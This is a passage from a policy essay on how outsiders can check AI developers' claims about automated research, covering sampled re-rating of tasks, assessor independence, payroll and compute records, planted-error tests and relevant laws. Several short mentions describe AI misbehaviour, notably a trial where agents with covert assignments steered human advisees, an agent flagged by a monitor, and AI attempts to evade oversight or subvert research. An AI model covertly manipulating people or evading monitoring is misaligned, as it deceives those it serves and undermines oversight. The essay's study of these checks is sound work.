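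This calculation assumes that every task counts equally. If the developer weights tasks by hours, a few very long ones could dominate the result and widen the margin. The assessor can avoid this by making a 20-hour task twenty times as likely to be selected as a one-hour task, and then counting the selected tasks equally.

Disagreement about how to grade the tasks may affect the result more than chance does. Suppose AI clearly led 32 of the 200 tasks, clearly didn't lead 128, and fell somewhere between "collaborates" and "leads" on the other 40. A strict rater would report that AI led 16% of the tasks, a generous one would report 36%, and counting half of the doubtful cases would give 26%. Having two people rate every task independently would show readers how much the result depends on where raters draw the line, though it wouldn't settle where the line belongs.

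The largest weakness is the pool. Imagine that a company's research really consists of 15,000 tasks and that AI leads 3,000 of them, or 20%. The company leaves 3,500 tasks that people did off the list, perhaps because planning meetings and abandoned ideas are hard to describe as tasks. The share on the list is then

3,000 / 11,500 ≈ 26%.

An assessor who re-rates 200 tasks from this list will probably get about 26% and confirm a figure that is 6 points too high. Re-rating more tasks from the list would make the assessor more confident in that figure without correcting it.

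The developer therefore shouldn't choose the pool. Financial auditors look for debts missing from a company's accounts by starting with outside records, such as suppliers' invoices, and checking whether the accounts include them. Someone assessing an AI developer could similarly pick 100 random hours from researchers' calendars, ask what each person was doing, and look for that work on the list. If the work from 20 of those hours is missing, the list omits about a fifth of the researchers' time. The list may still have gaps that nobody can trace, because calendars don't record ideas that researchers consider and reject outside working hours.

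A re-rating exercise also works for a developer that needs to keep secrets. The assessor would publish two percentages and a margin of error, from which rivals would learn almost nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. The outside evaluators that Anthropic promised in its September measurements post could carry it out.

### Who the assessor depends on

An assessor has interests of its own, and METR disclosed several, the most important of which is keeping its access. METR can study Anthropic only while Anthropic allows it, and according to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. An assessor that wants to keep its access may soften a criticism without meaning to.

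Money seems to be a smaller problem in METR's case. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can easily do without a fee from Anthropic. It does accept access and tokens from AI companies for its evaluations and research. Its donors presumably worry about AI risk more than most people do, and might be more interested in an alarming result than a dull one.

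Staff also move between assessors and developers. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was a reasonable response, but the usual problem is harder to see, because an assessor who hopes to apply for a job at Anthropic in two years has no talks or offer to disclose yet.

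*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and isn't independent. METR has written that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would have to withdraw from auditing somebody they had lived with or dated.

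Gyges is right about the authority and the ties, but wrote in September, before METR published its findings. An assessor that Anthropic had captured would be unlikely to have announced that the company had removed most of its best evidence, or that the company might have crossed a safety threshold. METR seems to reach its own conclusions but depends on developers for access. A developer can work around such an assessor, for example by refusing a request, without asking it to change what it writes.

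Anthropic's own standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part well. Operational independence is more doubtful for any assessor that works in the developer's offices, on its equipment, for as long as the developer allows.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

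Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence of how much these conditions matter. Many industrial plants there must hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many violations may lose the customer.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Of 473 plants, they randomly chose about half to leave the old system for two years. For these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians repeated a random selection of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

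Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution, probably because they could no longer expect a clean report.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment, the common fund or the rechecks would achieve alone. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI agent's role in a task. Two technicians at the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest raters can disagree about whether an agent "led" the task. Still, the auditors in both groups had the same training and measured the same things, so the 80% drop came from changing their incentives. AI assessors would probably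 respond to such incentives too.

AI assessments have few of these features so far:

- Nobody assigns the assessors at random. Anthropic chose METR, works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with others, including Hugging Face.
- No common fund pays them. METR's donations have a similar effect, since Anthropic can't punish it by withholding a fee, but an assessor without rich donors would have to find the money elsewhere.
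- No second organization rechecks the work. A colleague's review within METR helps, but outsiders can't repeat an analysis when they can't see the data.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding system, in which outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information, with safeguards for the auditors' independence. They define four levels of assurance, rising from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

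METR's assessment examined how a whole company does its research, rather than a single system. But it was time-limited and relied on records supplied by Anthropic, which could refuse requests. It would be a good way to catch mistakes and slanted wording by a company that mostly cooperates, though a company willing to falsify its records could probably have fooled METR.

Several of Gujarat's features would be fairly easy to copy. Even with only four qualified assessors, a neutral body could assign them to developers by lot each year, after removing anyone with a conflict of interest. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their compute. A second assessor could re-rate a random 40 of the 200 tasks. If the first assessor had misgraded one task in ten, the chance that the sample would include none of the errors would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. It would be harder to make developers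 accept an assessor they didn't choose, which may take government powers to compel access.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers object that outside assessment would expose their secrets. That risk is a serious reason not to publish everything, as METR's estimates of algorithmic progress might well have helped a rival. It is a much weaker reason to keep evidence from assessors, since Anthropic showed METR the evidence anyway. It also doesn't justify giving the developer the final say on every redaction. An independent referee with access to the evidence could judge whether a passage would help a competitor or merely embarrass the company. Many technical secrets also lose their value within a year or two, so the developer could agree in advance to publish them later.

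Some evidence supports the security objection. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A small nonprofit that holds the secrets of several AI developers would be an attractive target.

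A developer can let outside assessors examine confidential data without letting the data leave its control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes an arrangement like this, in which the assessors use Anthropic's equipment in Anthropic's offices. This protects the data, but Anthropic may be able to see every file the assessors open and could guess what they will criticize. A developer that wants readers to trust the result could let someone else hold the access logs.

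Cost is the weakest objection. METR's assessment took about

2.5 × 11 = 27.5

weeks of one person's work. Even if each assessor cost $500,000 a year, that would be about $264,000. At OpenAI's reported median of $2,400 a day, 110 researchers use that much AI in a single day. Re-rating 200 tasks would be cheaper still. With two raters spending an hour each on every task, it would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

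Assessments also take up the time of the developer's researchers, and an hour with a leading scientist may cost more than a week of the assessor's time. Qualified assessors are scarce too. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A fixed re-rating exercise would help with both shortages, because senior assessors could write the instructions once and train less experienced people to follow them at every developer.

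## Which records and laws make a false report costly?

Outside assessors see only what a developer shows them, but companies produce some useful evidence whether or not anyone is assessing them, because they keep records to pay salaries, file tax returns and buy computing power. A developer can easily reword a blog post, but to change the headcount in these records it has to hire or dismiss people, or lie to the tax office as well as the public.

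### Payrolls, computing bills and calendars

Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggest tracking automation through several records of this kind.

| Record | What it could show | Who can get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research headcount and hiring | A shrinking staff may mean that AI has taken over some of the work | The personnel department; outsiders can estimate it from LinkedIn | Funding, the job market and changes of strategy also affect it |
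| Pay | A widening gap between researchers may mean that AI multiplies the output of those who use it best | The personnel department, though publishing salaries is awkward | Rivals bidding for a few stars also widen the gap |
| Computing as a share of R&D spending | Money may be moving from people to machines | The finance department, which already tracks it for budgets and tax | A large training run or a rise in chip prices has the same effect |
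| Computing used by the company's own agents | How much work goes to agents, especially compared with what customers use | The staff who allocate computing power; outsiders can only guess | More efficient models lower it and wasteful agents raise it |
| Time records | Whether researchers now spend their days directing and checking agents | The company, if staff accept tracking software | They miss thinking away from the screen, and an hour of review may be careful or careless |

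Time records are probably the easiest of these to distort, because most companies would have to create them specially and staff would know what they were for.

Even an expensive distortion can be worth the money. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, hiring 100 people with nothing to do, just to look less automated, costs $50 million a year. That is less than a hundredth of a percent of the value of a company worth nearly $1 trillion. But any of the 100 people could tell a journalist that they had nothing to do.

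The spending share is easy to calculate but can mislead. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on researchers and $2 billion on computing for research, making computing 67% of the total. If it spends another $3 billion the next year on a single training run, the share rises to 83%, although nobody's job has changed. Comparing pay only with the computing that agents use would avoid this problem, and OpenAI's November report compared agent use with labor costs. The median of $2,400 a day comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days, which may be as much as many researchers earn. However, that is the price a customer would pay, and OpenAI presumably spends less to run its own models.

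Records are most useful when they can contradict each other. Imagine that a developer says its 500 researchers carefully review everything its agents produce. Time records show that each researcher spends ten hours a week on review, and the code system shows 100,000 changes a week. That leaves

500 × 10 × 60 / 100,000 = 3

minutes for each change. Neither record looks suspicious alone, but together they make "carefully" hard to believe.

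### Why hiring may boom just before people become unnecessary

Chan and colleagues, drawing on work by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation. While people remain the bottleneck, a company's research staff could stay large or even grow, rather than shrink steadily as AI takes over.

A research project that takes 100 hours might be worth $100,000 to the company. Ignoring the cost of the AI, each hour of human work yields $1,000 if people do the whole project, $10,000 if AI does 90 of the hours, and $100,000 if AI does 99. The company therefore has reason to hire more researchers and pay them more as people do less of each project, because each new researcher lets it finish many more projects. Once AI can do the last hour too, the company no longer needs any researchers.

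This depends on having enough computing power and good ideas for the extra projects. If the company can run only 1,000 projects a year, cutting the human work on each from 100 hours to 10 reduces the total from 100,000 hours to 10,000. At 2,000 hours per person a year, the company then needs five researchers instead of 50, long before full automation. So headcount grows only if the number of projects grows faster than the hours per project fall.

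A developer could therefore truthfully announce that it employs more researchers than ever and pays them more than ever, a month before it could do without them. The number of human hours needed per project would give more warning, but even that can't show how soon AI will be able to do the last hour of human work. Chan and colleagues caution that automating a final bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

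OpenAI similarly warned in September that the tasks hardest to automate may take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottleneck, according to *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The company also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It didn't credit this entirely to agents, because its computing power had also grown a lot.

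### When outsiders guess wrong

Outsiders can estimate some of the figures in these records without the developer's help, but their estimates can be badly off. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power used to train Claude (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic wrote that many had taken "considerably less" (quoted in backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A reply there pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since Anthropic had said only "most".

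An error like this can distort estimates of computing's share of spending. If a developer spends $1 billion each on researchers and computing, but an outsider guesses $3 billion for computing, the outsider will put the share at 75% instead of 50%. Overestimating computing power also makes researchers look less important, because outsiders then credit hardware with gains that came from better algorithms. Outsiders also can't tell from an estimate of computing power whether people or AI found those algorithms.

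The correction came from Anthropic itself and was flattering, since the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. But McCandlish accepted that disclosing the figure hurt the company competitively, which makes the figure a little more credible than self-praise that does the company no harm.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Payrolls can show that a developer employs reviewers, but not that the reviewers notice errors. An assessor could test whether they do by planting errors among real proposals. Pistillo and colleagues note that American law already requires a similar test of medical laboratories. The laboratories must process samples whose correct results the testers know but don't reveal, and they face sanctions if they fail.

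The developer should publish how much sound work its reviewers reject alongside their catch rate, because reviewers who reject everything will catch every planted error. If they reject 75% of the flawed proposals and 70% of the good ones, they can barely tell the two apart. The catch rate is also less precise when fewer errors are planted. Catching 45 out of 60 gives a rate of 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so a fall to 70% the next quarter could easily be chance.

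An Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite gives some reason to doubt that approval means independent judgment. AI agents in the trial had covert assignments to favor one option, and the people they advised chose it 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence.

A developer should measure speed too, because a reviewer may catch an error after the damage is done. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run ended two and a half hours after that. A company could truthfully describe this as human review within 20 minutes without disclosing when the run ended.

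### Which duties already exist

A developer risks more by publishing a false record if doing so is illegal. As of early December 2026, the main rules and proposals differ a lot in how directly they cover claims about staff.

| Rule or proposal | What it requires or forbids | Maximum penalty | Status | Does it cover claims about what staff add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | No "untrue statement of a material fact", and no misleading half-truth, in connection with buying or selling securities | Damages and fines; prison for deliberate fraud | In force | Yes, if the claim is specific and matters to investors |
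| California's SB 53 | No "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from a developer's frontier models or how it manages that risk | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 | Only if the claim concerns that risk or the developer's safety framework |
| California agency's recommendation | Mandatory reporting of automation levels | None yet | Advice to the governor | Partly: it covers how independently AI works |
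| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Signatories send model reports to the EU's AI Office; the Act punishes misleading answers to official requests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Act is in force; signing the code is voluntary | Only if the claim is in what the developer tells officials |
| US federal bills | New evaluations and powers to block dangerous models; one draft could require set levels of human oversight | None yet | Proposals before Congress | Mostly indirectly |

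Securities law has the widest reach. It applies to private companies such as OpenAI as well as listed ones, which is why the SEC could pursue Nate's founder. People who buy shares under a prospectus can also sue the company over a false statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. If a company sells $10 billion of shares and the price falls 20% when the truth comes out, it could owe up to $2 billion, less whatever part of the fall it can prove had another cause.

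But courts ignore vague praise. A shareholder could disprove "AI leads 26% of our research" if it were false, but not "AI is transforming our research." A statute also protects many forecasts that come with proper warnings, though it doesn't cover initial public offerings. A statement of opinion is usually safe if the company sincerely holds it and doesn't hide facts that undermine it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that pure silence doesn't violate the main antifraud rule, though a half-truth can.

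Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard a case could be to prove. The company wrote on November 2 that it may soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. In a 2021 ruling against Google's parent, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a warning that something could happen may mislead if it has already happened. METR published its estimate of roughly a doubling three days after Anthropic's amendment, but the estimate was so uncertain that a shareholder would struggle to prove Anthropic should have written "already" instead of "may soon".

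Disclosing the method also protects the developer. If it tells investors that its own model graded the tasks, they have little basis to complain later that the grading was generous.

### California's narrower rule

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers claims about human control when they concern the risk of a catastrophe, broadly an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It would probably cover "People approve every change to our safety monitoring" but might not cover "People set our research priorities." The law also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks. A false claim to be below an automated-research threshold could break this rule, but the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer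 has a strong defense when even METR finds the evidence ambiguous.

Large developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. These requirements don't make them report what their researchers contribute.

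The penalty is small for companies of this size. Anthropic's reported cash flow for the first half of 2026 averaged about $900,000 an hour, so it could have paid the maximum fine for one violation in a little over an hour. The embarrassment of being sued by the state's attorney general would probably deter it more.

The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Anthropic's account, most of this year's Claude models fall below that. According to IT之家, McCandlish argued that the threshold can miss capable models and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms that California officials considered the incident below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the computing threshold for large developers to 10²⁵,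 the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. This would bring more Claude models under regulation and so add to Anthropic's own obligations.

### Employees who know how the number was made

Insiders are often the only people who know that a figure is misleading, as they were at Presto and Nate. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and tell them each month what the company is doing about their report. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who watched a colleague regrade tasks until the automation share looked better would usually not be protected.

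Other laws may help that engineer more. California separately protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or their superiors. If the figure misled investors, the engineer could also go to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. No law protects an employee well for revealing that a true figure gives the wrong impression, though this is probably a more common problem than false figures.

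### What California, the EU and Congress might add

The California Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring developers to report automation levels in much the same way Anthropic already does voluntarily, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the wider package would require independent testing and let the state cap recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

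Requiring developers to report automation levels would make them easier to compare. Combining this requirement with a cap, however, would give developers a new reason to report a low figure, because a high one could lead the state to restrict their research.

In Europe, the code of practice treats the ability to automate AI research as one possible source of systemic risk. Signatories therefore have some reason to discuss it in their model reports, but they don't have to state what their own staff contribute. The AI Act's fines are much larger than California's. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be €1.5 billion. The fines apply to misleading answers to formal requests, so the EU could make the duty to answer truthfully far more relevant to staff contribution without a new law, by formally asking developers about it.

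*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a license to release advanced models. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

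The SAFE draft comes closest to regulating human contribution itself. A company would have to show that its people oversee the work, not just avoid lying about it, and evaluators on site could check. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, when the staff's role may be very different. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

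### Telling the government, the public or both

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive measures, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with AI's part in high-stakes decisions, AI's attempts to subvert research, the use of computing power and its share of spending. California already has a limited model for this, which requires its Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized yearly totals of critical safety incidents from 2027.

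Confidential reports let developers include details that would help rivals if published. But a developer that wants to avoid government intervention could understate automation more safely in a confidential report than in a public one, because investors who would prefer a high figure won't see it.

Aggregate figures also have problems when there are so few developers. If two companies report and the published average is 50%, the one that reported 30% can work out that its rival reported 70%. If four companies report 30%, 30%, 30% and 90%, the average is 45%, which hides the company at 90%, the one the public most needs to know about. Pistillo and colleagues describe the same problem within a single company, where a modest overall share can hide one line of research in which AI leads every task. A government could publish the highest figure as well as the average without naming the company,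 though people would guess which one it was.

Publication lets far more people look for mistakes. A sensible compromise would be for developers to publish a few simple figures with their definitions and give the government the underlying records. Officials could then compare what a developer tells them with what it tells the public. METR's comparison of two versions of an Anthropic report showed how useful this can be, and a government could make such comparisons without needing the company's permission each time.

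### Won't developers game any figure they have to report?

Once a number has consequences, people find ways to change it without changing what it measures. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this argument in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to an OpenAI proposal for limits based partly on pretraining loss. This loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan argued that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A limit on loss would also have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its o3, although o3 scored higher on Anthropic's measure of general ability (149 against 137).

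A cap on automation levels would be just as easy to evade. Suppose the cap is 50%, and AI leads 9,000 of a developer's 15,000 tasks, or 60%. The developer could have a person choose between two nearly identical options in 1,500 of the AI-led tasks and label those tasks "AI collaborates". At a minute each, this would take 25 hours of staff time and bring the share down to 50%.

But the same trick would show up in other measures. Time records would show that people had spent only a minute on each of those tasks, and tests with planted errors would show that they caught almost none. Kaplan similarly proposes tracking several things together, including AI's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer faking several figures at once would have to keep them consistent with each other and with its payroll.

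Gaming is therefore a good reason not to attach automatic penalties to one number, but it is a weak argument against mandatory reporting, since developers can already choose flattering measures when they report voluntarily. A mandate at least makes them use the same definition in good years and bad. The regulator will have to change the definition as the work changes. When it does, it should require a year of figures under both versions, so that no developer can use the change to hide a jump in its figures.

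OpenAI supports mandatory tracking, at least in principle. In September it asked for a law on tracking progress toward recursive self-improvement, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backs common transparency rules and government measures that "facilitate monitoring and coordination". OpenAI has already built much of the necessary measurement, so a mandate might burden its rivals more, especially if the law adopted OpenAI's definitions. But under the law it has asked for, OpenAI could no longer stop reporting when the numbers become embarrassing, as it could if reporting were voluntary.
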